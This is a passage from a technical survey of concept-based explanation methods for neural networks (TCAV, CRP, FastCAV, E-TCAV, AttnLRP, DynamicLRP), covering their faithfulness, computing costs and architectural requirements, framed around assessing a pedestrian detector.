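The surrogate of Yeh and colleagues, which learned about a million parameters, did far better with meaningless concepts than with perfect ones. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different objective, it agreed with the network in about 6% of cases whatever the explanation, so its score did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. A likely reason for the 97.6% is that many random directions together preserve much of the information in an activation, which a flexible model can then decode. The figure may be right as a finding about sufficiency, but it shows that a high completeness score is possible with meaningless concepts. The ICE surrogate ignores importances, so it could not detect that they were random. SURF's probability error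 responded to both changes. In the middle row, agreement on the top class stayed high, at 97.5%, while the rest of the output was badly wrong, so simpler metrics can miss large errors.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts automatically, using an image classifier with five concepts per class. The most faithful method, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195. The next best had an error of 0.384 and the worst 0.932. ICE's predicted class matched the network's for 98.9% of the images, yet its probability error was 0.628. For a network that estimates age from faces, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods was faithful in the settings they tested.

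That verdict depends partly on how demanding the test is. SURF's surrogate has the same form as a final linear layer, so the layer's own weights were certain to get a perfect result. Most of the methods find concepts for one class at a time, which Kumar and Ahuja themselves cite as a reason for large errors when SURF evaluates all outputs. This would affect a detector with a single "pedestrian" output less.

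The study also covers neither TCAV nor CRP. A TCAV score would be a poor importance weight in a weighted sum because it doesn't distinguish weak influences from strong ones. CRP relevances add up to the logit by design, at least approximately, so reproducing the logit from them would prove little. SURF works only at the final layer, so it could not assess a concept score from the middle of a detector.

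### What an assessor could claim

Each reading of "learned" supports a different sentence in the assurance case for the pedestrian detector.

| Reading | Measure | An assessor could claim | An assessor could not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Held-out accuracy of the CAV classifier | A simple rule can tell from this layer whether legs are visible in images like the auditor's | The detector takes any account of legs |
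| Used | Sensitivities or CRP relevances | For most test pedestrians, the output rises along the direction labelled "legs" | The direction stands for legs and nothing that correlates with them |
| Located correctly | Overlap with labelled masks | The layer's response to "legs" falls on legs | The response affects the output |
| Jointly sufficient | Completeness score | The listed concepts retain enough information to recover most correct detections | The detector computes its output from these concepts |
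| Faithful | Error of a simple surrogate over all outputs | A weighted sum of the concepts reproduces the detector's outputs on the test data | The concepts mean what their names suggest |

Premise 1 requires that the model use the concept, which is hard to establish without evidence of location and a check on correlated concepts. An assessor with all of this evidence could write that, on the test images, activity that coincides with legs raises the detector's output, and that visible heads or painted stripes do not account for the effect. That is respectable evidence for the goal "the network uses essential concepts", but it does not show that the detector will find a person when only their legs are visible. The assessor would need images of such people and a count of how many the detector misses to show that.

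## What the scores cost to compute on large models

Whether an assessor can realistically compute scores for every essential concept, and recompute them after each retraining, depends on whether most of the work is in labelling examples, fitting CAVs, or running the network forwards and backwards.

### The cost of one TCAV score

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, give the time needed to compute one TCAV score from one CAV as

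$$Q_{\mathrm{TCAV}}=O\Big(\mathcal{T}(M,D_l)+N\big(C_{fp}(l)+C_{bp}(l)+D_l\big)\Big).$$

The $O$ means that the formula describes how the time grows, ignoring constant factors. The first term is the time to train the linear classifier, which depends on the number of examples $M$ and the number of units $D_l$ in layer $l$. The rest is the time to process the $N$ images of the class. Each image needs a forward pass, $C_{fp}(l)$, a backward pass from the logit down to layer $l$, $C_{bp}(l)$, and a dot product between the gradient and the CAV, which takes $D_l$ multiplications.

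The formula leaves out two smaller computations. One is running the $M$ examples through the network to get the activations for training a classifier. The other is continuing the forward pass for each class image beyond layer $l$ to the output, where the backward pass starts.

### A budget for ten concepts

Suppose an assessor wants scores for 10 concepts, 5 classes and 4 layers, using 1,000 images per class. For each concept and layer, the assessor fits 30 CAVs, each against a different random set. Because a CAV does not depend on the class, this takes 10 × 4 × 30 = 1,200 fits. Sensitivities are calculated for every CAV and every image in each class, which gives 10 × 5 × 4 × 30 × 1,000 = 6,000,000 of them. A program that applied the formula separately to each combination would run six million backward passes.

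Nearly all of those passes would repeat earlier work. A sensitivity is the dot product of a gradient and a CAV, and the gradient depends on the image, the class and the layer but not on the concept. One backward pass from the class logit also gives the gradients at all four layers. The program can therefore run 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 backward passes, store the gradients and reuse them for every CAV. A graphics processor can quickly compute the remaining six million dot products.

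The table adds the examples, assuming 60 images per concept and 30 random sets of 60 that all concepts share.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept images | concepts × 60 | 600 |
| Forward passes for the examples | 600 + 30 × 60 | 2,400 |
| CAV fits | concepts × layers × CAVs | 1,200 |
| Backward passes, with reuse | classes × images | 5,000 |
| Gradient vectors to store | classes × images × layers | 20,000 |
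| Dot products | all five factors | 6,000,000 |

An eleventh concept would add 60 labelled images, 120 fits and 600,000 dot products, but no backward passes.

Reusing the gradients requires storing them. If each layer has 100,352 units, like the last convolutional layer of the widely used image classifier ResNet50, 20,000 gradients in 32-bit numbers take up about 8 GB. With about a million units per layer, as in some recent image models, they take up 84 GB. The analyst can avoid storing them by fitting all the CAVs first, then multiplying each gradient by the CAVs as soon as it is computed and discarding it. The 1,200 CAVs take up only about 0.5 GB for layers of 100,352 units. Storing the gradients is worthwhile mainly if the assessor may ask for more concepts later.

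### Labelled examples

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that concept examples are costly to annotate, whereas random examples can be drawn freely from large unlabelled collections. They report that concepts in Broden, a standard collection of annotated images, have about 50 examples on average. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, tested different numbers of examples on three image networks and recommend at least 60 per concept, which is more than the average Broden concept has.

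The assessor also needs labelled images held out from the fit to check the CAV's accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted CAVs on 60 of the 120 images for each texture and kept the other 60 for validation. Doing the same for ten concepts would take 1,200 labelled images. Checking for correlated concepts takes even more labels, because each image must be annotated for all ten concepts.

More repetitions need not mean more labelling. Schnoor and colleagues describe repeated TCAV as splitting $s \cdot n$ examples into $s$ disjoint subsets of size $n$. For random images, 30 subsets of 60 require 1,800 pictures, but none of them need labels. If the analyst also wanted a fresh set of concept images for each repetition, every concept would need 1,800 labelled pictures.

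The cost of labelling depends as much on who has to do it as on the number of images. Aslam and colleagues used 200 images per concept for attributes of faces, such as wearing a necktie, which almost anyone can recognise. For skin lesion concepts, such as irregular streaks and atypical pigmentation, they used 70 images each from a collection that was already annotated. An assessor who needs a medical concept that no existing collection covers has to pay specialists to label images.

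Examples need not be collected by hand. For a text classifier, Aslam and colleagues had a chatbot write the examples of the concept "neutral". Schmalwasser and colleagues mention methods that start from a word and use a model trained on both images and text to find a matching direction in the network under study. Both approaches save labour, but an assurance case that used them would need evidence that the chatbot or the second model represents the concept correctly.

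### Replacing the fitted classifier with averages

Kim and colleagues' original method usually obtains a CAV from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, replaces this optimisation with averages:

$$v_C^l\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\big(f_l(x)-\hat\mu\big),$$

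where $D_c$ is the set of concept examples and $\hat\mu$ is the average activation of the concept and random examples together. The result, scaled to length 1, points from the overall average towards the concept average. This is the same direction as the difference between the two group averages, the shortcut that produced the CAV for "legs" in the toy detector with a head unit and a legs unit.

FastCAV goes through the data once, so each fit takes time proportional to $nd$ for $n$ examples and $d$ units. The SVM implementation that Schmalwasser and colleagues found fastest makes $T$ passes, so it takes time proportional to $Tnd$. FastCAV is therefore much faster per fit, but with either method a layer with ten times as many units takes about ten times as long.

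Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV's averages give the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a more elaborate classical method for separating two groups, if the activations of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction. An SVM agrees with Fisher's discriminant computed on its support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary. In layers with far more units than examples, most examples are support vectors, and their share among the random images ranged from 79% to almost 100%. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, so the case for FastCAV rests mainly on measurements.

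FastCAV was on average 46.4 times as fast as the SVM, and at best 63.6 times as fast. The table gives results for the last layer before classification in four image networks. Its last column gives the cosine between the two methods' CAVs, where 1 means identical directions.

| Network | Units | SVM, seconds per CAV | FastCAV, seconds per CAV | SVM accuracy | FastCAV accuracy | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
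| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 13.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 45.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 252.2 | 6.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 312.4 | 6.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

At these rates, the 1,200 fits in the budget would take 4.6 hours with SVMs and 6 minutes with FastCAV for layers like ResNet50's. For layers like EVA-02's, they would take three and a half days with SVMs and two hours with FastCAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran all the fits on CPUs. The absolute times are a weak basis for planning. Averaged over ResNet50's layers, SVMs took 135.4 seconds per CAV in their main experiment but 2.9 seconds in a smaller rerun in the appendix. FastCAV was much faster than SVMs in both.

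The cosines matter more to an assessor than the accuracies. A cosine of 0.68 corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, so two CAVs can separate the same images almost equally well and still point in clearly different directions. For some images, the sensitivity could be positive along one CAV and negative along the other. In the examples that Schmalwasser and colleagues inspected, the two methods led to the same conclusions. For the class "ladybug", both gave polka dots and stripes more importance than zigzags. But these were individual examples, so anyone who switches to FastCAV to save time in an assurance case should not compare the new scores with earlier ones from SVMs.

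The speed makes repeated assessment realistic. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked textures through the training of a ResNet50. After every pass through the training data, they computed CAVs against 100 random sets at four layers, for a total of 400 CAVs per texture. They say limited computing power had previously kept them from such an analysis.

FastCAV does not change the labelling or the passes through the network. Aslam and colleagues object that the second step of TCAV, computing the sensitivities, therefore still takes a lot of computation.

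### Skipping the backward passes

Their own method, E-TCAV, addresses this second step. Many image classifiers end with a layer that averages over image positions, followed by a single affine map, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. At the penultimate layer, the logit of class $k$ for an activation $a$ is then

$$h_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k .$$

The gradient of this expression with respect to $a$ is $w_k$, whatever the value of $a$. The sensitivity is therefore

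$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v_C=w_k\cdot v_C$$

for every image. Either all the sensitivities are positive or none are, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_k\cdot v_C>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is why every image had the same sensitivity in the toy detector, whose logit was a fixed multiple of one unit's output.

To obtain the score, the program reads $w_k$ from the finished network and multiplies it by the CAV. It needs no class images and no forward or backward passes for them. With $p$ for the penultimate layer, the cost falls to

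$$Q_{\mathrm{E\text{-}TCAV}}=O\big(\mathcal{T}(M,D_p)+D_p\big).$$

The CAV itself also takes less compute. In ResNet50, averaging over 49 positions reduces the 100,352 units of the last convolutional layer to 2,048. Aslam and colleagues recommend a CAV based on averages here too, and propose using the penultimate layer's score in place of scores from the few layers just before it. This assumes that the layers' scores agree, which they usually did in the tests, but not always.

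Aslam and colleagues timed E-TCAV against standard TCAV on three image networks. At the penultimate layer, using the theorem reduced running time by 16.4% for Inception, 18.0% for DenseNet and 23.4% for ResNet50. Across all the layers tested, including those where the penultimate layer's score stood in for their own, the savings ranged from 12.5% to 31.9%, which makes the analysis at most about 1.5 times as fast.

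These figures look modest because the percentage saved at the penultimate layer cannot exceed the share of the running time originally spent on the sensitivities. In these tests that share was below a quarter, and the rest went to other work, such as obtaining activations for the examples and fitting the CAVs. The claim that E-TCAV guarantees speed-ups that grow linearly with the size of the network and the number of class images holds for the time saved in seconds, which Aslam and colleagues plot against the number of parameters. For example, doubling the number of images doubles the number of passes skipped.

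Removing the sensitivities would save a larger percentage of the time once the fits are fast. If the fits take 80 minutes and the sensitivities 20, removing the sensitivities saves 20% of the time. If FastCAV first cuts the fits to under 2 minutes, removing the sensitivities saves more than 90% of the remaining time. The objection by Aslam and colleagues is therefore weak for the programs they timed but strong for an analyst who already uses FastCAV.

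The shortcut has a drawback for assurance because, at the penultimate layer, the score no longer reflects how widespread a concept's influence is within the class. Replacing the test images with 1,000 pictures of half-hidden pedestrians would not change the score. An average of 0.8 over 30 CAVs means that 24 CAVs gave a score of 1 and 6 gave 0, so an assessor would be wrong to conclude that legs matter for 80% of pedestrians.

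### The cost of CRP

With CRP, the number of backward passes depends on whether the assessor wants numerical scores or heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues implement each set of conditions as a single masked backward pass. A concept of twenty channels in one layer needs only one pass, because the mask can let all twenty through.

Ordinary LRP is often enough if the analyst needs only the scores. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) notes that an LRP pass computes the relevance of the intermediate units before it reaches the pixels. The analyst can add up a channel's relevance over all positions to get its contribution to the prediction. In the budget above, 5,000 passes would give the relevance of every channel in all four layers for every image and its class.

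CRP takes a lot of computation because of its heatmaps. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a convolutional network that works on DNA sequences. The study runs a separate masked pass for each unit to find which bases that unit responds to in producing a given output. For 5,000 images, heatmaps for 10 concepts in each of 4 layers would take 200,000 passes, and heatmaps for all 512 channels of a single layer would take 2.56 million.

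An assessor rarely needs all of these. Achtibat and colleagues rank the channels by relevance and examine the highest ones. This keeps the computation small, but it works better for finding what the network relies on than for checking a fixed list of concepts. If the channels for "legs" rank low, the analyst has to find them some other way before reporting that their relevance is low.

### How the costs grow in language models

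Language models shift the balance between fitting CAVs and computing gradients. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. For a transformer, the standard design of such models, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) approximates the operations in a forward pass and the number of parameters as

$$F\approx 2Ln^2d+12Lnd^2,\qquad P\approx 12Ld^2,$$

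where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the number of tokens and $d$ the length of each token's vector.

A small model with 12 layers and vectors of length 768 has about 85 million parameters by this formula and needs about 100 billion operations to process a text of 1,000 tokens. A model with 64 layers and vectors of length 5,120 has about 20 billion parameters and needs about 21 trillion operations for the same text, roughly 200 times as many. But the vector from which the analyst fits a CAV is less than 7 times as long. It is also much shorter than the 100,352 numbers from ResNet50, provided the analyst uses one token per text or averages over tokens. FastCAV can therefore save less computation in large language models, and avoiding unnecessary passes matters more.

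The formula also gives a rough estimate of the ten-concept budget for the larger model, assuming that a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass and that the hardware sustains 100 trillion operations per second. With 1,000-token texts in place of images, 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes would take about 35 minutes, and six million of each would take 29 days. Storing the gradients would require about 0.4 GB for one token per text, or about 410 GB for all 1,000 tokens.

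Long texts further increase the computation because the first term of $F$ grows with the square of $n$. This term exceeds the second when the text has more than $6d$ tokens, about 31,000 for the larger model. Well beyond that length, doubling the text nearly quadruples the computation.

Measured run times for a related kind of analysis are in hours rather than months. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examines features from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of a language model's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On one graphics card with 40 GB of memory, a forward pass over 24 million tokens took about 5 hours. Analyzing 1,000 features, including forward and backward passes, took about 8 hours. Measuring the features' effects on 15 possible next tokens instead of one added about 12 hours. TCAV similarly requires more computation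 when an assessor asks about several outputs, because each output needs its own gradient.

The study kept storage manageable, at about 12 GB per layer, by saving only the active features. Storing all of the roughly 16,000 values for every token as 32-bit numbers would have taken about 1.5 terabytes per layer. An ordinary layer's activations are not this sparse, so a TCAV analyst has to limit storage by keeping fewer tokens.

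Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) did reach a limit. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, they search language models for concepts that form curved regions in activation space rather than straight directions. They stopped at models with about 32 billion parameters and at about 100,000 tokens. They attribute the limit on model size partly to computing power and partly to their research question, which did not require larger models. The token limit is due to the algorithm that groups similar activations into clusters, which accounts for most of the method's computation.

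TCAV and CRP do not use clustering, so the 100,000-token limit does not apply to them. It applies when an assessor suspects that a straight direction misrepresents a concept and wants to search for a curved region instead. Wenkmann and Garreau report a milder form of this trade-off. Computing time grew linearly with the number of random examples for ordinary CAVs, but quadratically for concept activation regions, a variant that allows curved boundaries.

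Evidence on TCAV itself comes from smaller models. Wenkmann and Garreau extracted CAVs from SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and Aslam and colleagues tested a much smaller text classifier. None of these studies measured how long TCAV or CRP takes on a language model with 30 billion parameters, so they don't directly test the 35-minute estimate. The estimate also leaves out memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the 20-billion-parameter model alone would fill the 40 GB card used in *Circuit Insights*, so the analyst would need a larger card or several cards.

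### Prohibitive and inconvenient costs

Most of the computation for a fixed list of concepts is inconvenient but feasible. An analyst who reuses gradients needs thousands of passes, which a developer able to train a large model can run. Repetition is feasible too. When Wenkmann and Garreau doubled the number of runs, the computation took about 1.5 times as long. An assessor should therefore be sceptical of a developer who cites the amount of computation as the reason for reporting a single CAV per concept.

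Some analyses are impractical only because of how the analyst runs them. Six million separate backward passes through a large language model are one example. Another is fitting SVMs at all the chosen layers of RegNetY, where the activations had 1.9 million units on average. Schmalwasser and colleagues abandoned their attempt after more than four days, while FastCAV needed about 8 seconds per CAV.

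Even with efficient software, an assessor who has no fixed list needs a lot of computation to examine every channel for every image, or to search for curved concepts in millions of tokens. Arguing that a detector uses legs does not require such a search, but arguing that it uses nothing undesirable might, because nobody can list every spurious cue in advance.

Faster algorithms reduce human work the least, and the human work that recurs after retraining differs between the two families. With CAVs, the analyst has to recompute the vectors and gradients but can reuse the labelled pictures of legs, as long as "legs" still means the same thing in the requirement. With CRP, somebody has to recheck the channel names for every new version, because a person assigned them for the old network and retraining may have changed what each channel responds to. For a detector with frequent updates, this could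 take longer than all the backward passes.

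## Which model architectures the methods support

Faster software helps only if the method works on the model. Researchers developed TCAV and CRP mainly on convolutional image classifiers, which have one output per class and consist of operations LRP could already handle. A car may instead rely on an object detector or a transformer, and a hospital may use a diagnostic model that runs on another company's servers.

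| Requirement | Scores that need it | Models that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights and activations | TCAV and CRP | Closed models that customers reach only through an interface |
| A usable gradient from the chosen layer to a single output | TCAV | Models with non-differentiable steps, such as random forests; object detectors, until the analyst selects or combines outputs |
| A propagation rule for every operation between the output and the chosen units | CRP | Transformers under the standard LRP rules; newer designs with operations that the software lacks |
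| A concept that lies along one direction, or in a known set of channels | TCAV (direction), CRP (channels) | Any network that scatters examples of the concept over separate clusters |

A customer who can only send inputs to a hosted model and read its answers cannot compute a TCAV score or a CRP relevance, because they have no access to the model's activations or gradients. The provider could compute them, but an independent assessor would then have to trust the provider's analysis or negotiate access.

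A gradient can also exist but be useless. Suppose a detector reports "pedestrian" whenever a probability exceeds 0.5. A tiny step along the CAV almost never moves the probability across 0.5, so the derivative of the yes-or-no answer is 0 for practically every image, and every concept gets a TCAV score of 0. Analysts avoid this by using the logit before the cut-off, and at a penultimate layer followed by an affine map they can read the gradient from the weights. They can't do this with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, because its trees consist of yes-or-no splits and it has no layers in which to look for a concept.

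It matters why a model fails a method's requirement. Some combinations of method and model are impossible in principle, while others only need someone to write the code. In other cases, the software runs and returns a number, but nobody has checked such numbers against a known answer for that type of model.

### Why attention needs special rules

Transformers can process images as well as text, with small patches of the image as tokens. Their attention layers pass information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights:

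$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad O=AV .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $A$ contains the attention weights.

LRP's proportional rule assumes that each contribution is an activation times a fixed, learned weight, so it assigns all the relevance to the activation. In the product $AV$, both factors depend on the input and both affect the output.

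Gradient times input is an obvious way to divide relevance between the factors of a product, but it assigns too much in total. It multiplies each factor by the output's rate of change with respect to that factor, which in a linear layer without constants gives the same result as the proportional rule. For example, if $a = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, their product $y = a\cdot v$ is 2. The rate of change is 4 for $a$ and 0.5 for $v$, so if $y$ has a relevance of 2, $a$ receives 0.5 × 4 = 2 and $v$ receives 4 × 0.5 = 2. The total is 4, twice the relevance available, and with three factors it would be three times the relevance available. An assessor could then no longer read a unit's relevance as its share of the logit.

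In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed a variant now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. In the example, $v$ receives 2 and $a$ receives 0. This conserves relevance, but none of it reaches the queries and keys, so the analysis cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

### How AttnLRP divides relevance in a transformer

Several of the researchers behind CRP took a different approach. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, approximate each operation by a linear function near a reference point and derive a propagation rule from the approximation. For a product of $N$ factors, the rule is an equal split:

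$$R_i=\frac{1}{N}\,R .$$

In the example, $a$ and $v$ receive 1 each, so the total is again 2. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, give the same split: the product is 0 if either factor is 0, so both factors get equal credit.

A matrix product adds up many such terms, so the calculation has two steps. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.5 each, and their values are 4 and 2. The terms are 2 and 1, the output is 3, and its relevance is also 3. The proportional rule first assigns 2 to the first term and 1 to the second. The equal split then gives 1 each to the first weight and value, and 0.5 each to the second pair. In general, the attention weight $A_{ji}$ receives

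$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}} ,$$

where the 2 in the denominator does the halving and $\varepsilon$ is the usual small constant.

Softmax poses a different problem. If all the scores are 0, it still produces equal, positive weights, so part of its output is not due to any of its inputs. AttnLRP assigns that part to a hidden constant, or bias. A score $x_i$ with the resulting weight $s_i$ receives

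$$R_{x_i}=x_i\Big(R_{s_i}-s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big).$$

When all the scores are 0, every $R_{x_i}$ is 0 and the bias absorbs all the incoming relevance. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved because its destination is known, but a sum of the relevances of named units omits it.

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide each token's vector by its spread. A linear approximation at the actual input would send about 99% of the relevance into the bias. AttnLRP treats the spread as a constant, as Ali and colleagues proposed, and passes the relevance through unchanged.

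To test the method, Achtibat and colleagues removed the most relevant tokens or image patches first and recorded how fast the model's output fell. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means that the relevance scores better separate important parts of the input from unimportant ones. For two question-answering models, they counted how often the most relevant token lay within the correct answer.

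| Model and task | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews (area) | 2.50 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia (area) | 10.93 | 7.85 | 9.79 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet (area) | 6.19 | 2.53 | 4.71 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (share correct) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (share correct) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The language model results are good evidence for the new rules. The vision transformer result is less clear, because AttnLRP also uses the γ-rule there, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and reduces noise. When Achtibat and colleagues added the γ-rule to CP-LRP, its area rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so almost all of the improvement came from noise reduction rather than the treatment of attention. They acknowledge that analysts still have to tune γ for vision transformers. An assessor would need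 to know who chose the value of γ and by what criterion.

For concept scores, the relevance of hidden units matters more than that of words or pixels. AttnLRP computes hidden-unit relevance while computing input relevance, and its software library, LXT, provides it for every neuron. Achtibat and colleagues looked for the neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, that were most relevant to predicting "Arctic" as the completion of a sentence about where polar bears live. One neuron in layer 17 responded to sentences about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model's completion put the bears in a candy store.

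This experiment intervenes in the network, so it is direct evidence that these neurons affect the output. But it covers a handful of neurons that the researchers picked as illustrations, and it combines two changes, so it does not isolate the effect of switching off the "cold" neuron.

### An objection to the equal split

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split depends on how a programmer groups the factors. For example, let $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, so that $y$ and its relevance are both 24.

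| Order of computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the product $x_1x_2$ and the factor $x_3$ receive 12 each, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ then share the product's 12. If the software treated all three factors as one operation, the rule would give each of them 8, even though the function is the same.

They confirmed the effect with two attention networks without softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had identical weights and outputs and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. The correlation between their AttnLRP relevances was 0.79, where 1 would mean full agreement. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering, so the experiment does not measure how large the effect is in practice.

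You et al. also compared relevances with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is masked. For the language model BERT on a set of short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. They attribute the gap to the softmax rule, mainly in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

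This does not settle which method is better. When You and colleagues removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones. Leave-one-out is also a debatable reference. It gives each factor in the example a score of 24, and it can give two words with the same meaning scores near 0, because either can replace the other. An assessor who receives a relevance score for a transformer should at least ask which rules produced it, because scores can differ widely between variants that all have published support.

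### DynamicLRP and rules for elementary operations

Most LRP software attaches its rules to modules, the ready-made blocks (such as attention or normalisation) that programmers assemble into a network, so each new kind of block needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) notes that LXT supports a fixed list of model families and needs a specially adapted copy of each model's code.

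Lee and Millan Arias's alternative, DynamicLRP, works on the elementary operations inside the blocks, such as additions, multiplications and matrix products. Deep learning software records these operations in a computation graph, which it uses to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards and applies a relevance rule at each node. Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations, and any model built only from these needs no model-specific code.

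The main difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients require. Consider the addition $c = a + b$. The rate of change of $c$ is 1 with respect to both terms, whatever their values, so the software has no reason to keep $a$ and $b$. To divide relevance between them, DynamicLRP needs to know their sizes. The rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest is

$$R_a=\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c ,\qquad R_b=\frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_c .$$

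When the program reaches such a node, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and moves on through the graph until it finds a node with a stored value. From there it recalculates the missing $a$ and $b$, divides the relevance, and applies the rules of all the nodes it passed. This avoids a second pass through the graph.

This addition rule has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. It divides relevance by absolute size, which Bach and colleagues warned against, so a term that lowers the sum can still receive positive relevance. If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and the relevance of the sum is 2, the rule assigns 1.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$, whereas the proportional rule would assign 3 and −1. Transformers add each block's output to its input, so the rule would apply throughout the network, and a concept that counts against "pedestrian" could end up with positive relevance.

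Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for images, text, speech and charts. Their rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 nodes, or 99.92%. Of the 25 nodes without a rule, one was in the speech model Wav2Vec2 and 24 were in Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. For an assessor, the number of fully covered models, 13 of 15, is more informative than the share of nodes covered, because relevance cannot propagate past a node without a rule. The missing rules concern only two operations, and Lee and Millan Arias consider them easy to add.

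DynamicLRP's relevance scores were tested for quality on four of the 15 models. On the convolutional network VGG16, the area between the removal curves was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for the established LRP library Zennit. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both reached 1.46, but DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test, so the result provides no evidence for the softmax rule. On two question-answering models, the most relevant token lay within the model's own answer in 97.5% and 98.6% of cases, and within the correct answer in 93.7% and 95.1%. These models answer by selecting a passage from the text, so high relevance in that passage is a fairly undemanding test.

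DynamicLRP's overhead was moderate. On the vision transformer, it was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 iterations per second compared with 6.0) but used more graphics memory (1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB). On VGG16, it was slower than Zennit (21.8 iterations per second compared with 29.4) and used more memory (2.3 GB compared with 1.4 GB). It needs the extra memory because it keeps the whole computation graph. Lee and Millan Arias describe the method as practical for models with 100 million to one billion parameters, which excludes most large language models.

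All four tests concern the relevance of pixels and words. CRP masks hidden units, which none of the tests do, so they support DynamicLRP as a basis for concept scores only indirectly. DynamicLRP's coverage of every operation also doesn't identify which units represent a concept such as "legs".

### Object detectors with many outputs

A classifier produces one logit per class, and the analyst picks the one to explain. A detector produces thousands of candidate boxes per image, each with coordinates and a score for every class. Non-maximum suppression then discards boxes that overlap with a higher-scoring one. The analyst must choose which of these outputs to explain before measuring whether a concept such as "legs" contributes to it.

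Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, test a whole image, a selection of objects or a single detection. For a whole image, they start the backward pass from all the positive values in the detector's raw output, before the filter, and scale them to lie between 0 and 1. For a selection or a single detection, they use a mask that keeps only the chosen boxes and classes. They explain the class values and ignore the coordinates, so the result can support a claim about why the detector reported a pedestrian, but not about why it placed the box where it did.

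Dropping negative values from the whole-image test keeps them from obscuring the positive ones, but it also hides evidence against an object. The other tests start from objects the detector found, whereas a safety assessor worries most about pedestrians the detector missed. To analyze a missed pedestrian, the analyst would have to start from the raw value of a candidate box that never became a detection.

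Their method combines CAVs with LRP. It first fits a CAV for a concept such as "wheel" from labelled examples. LRP then carries the relevance from the chosen outputs down to the layer of the CAV, where the software projects it onto the concept's direction:

$$R_{CAV}=R\cdot v_C^l .$$

From there, LRP propagates relevance back to the pixels. The analyst defines the concept in advance, as in TCAV, and gets a heatmap for an individual image, as in CRP.

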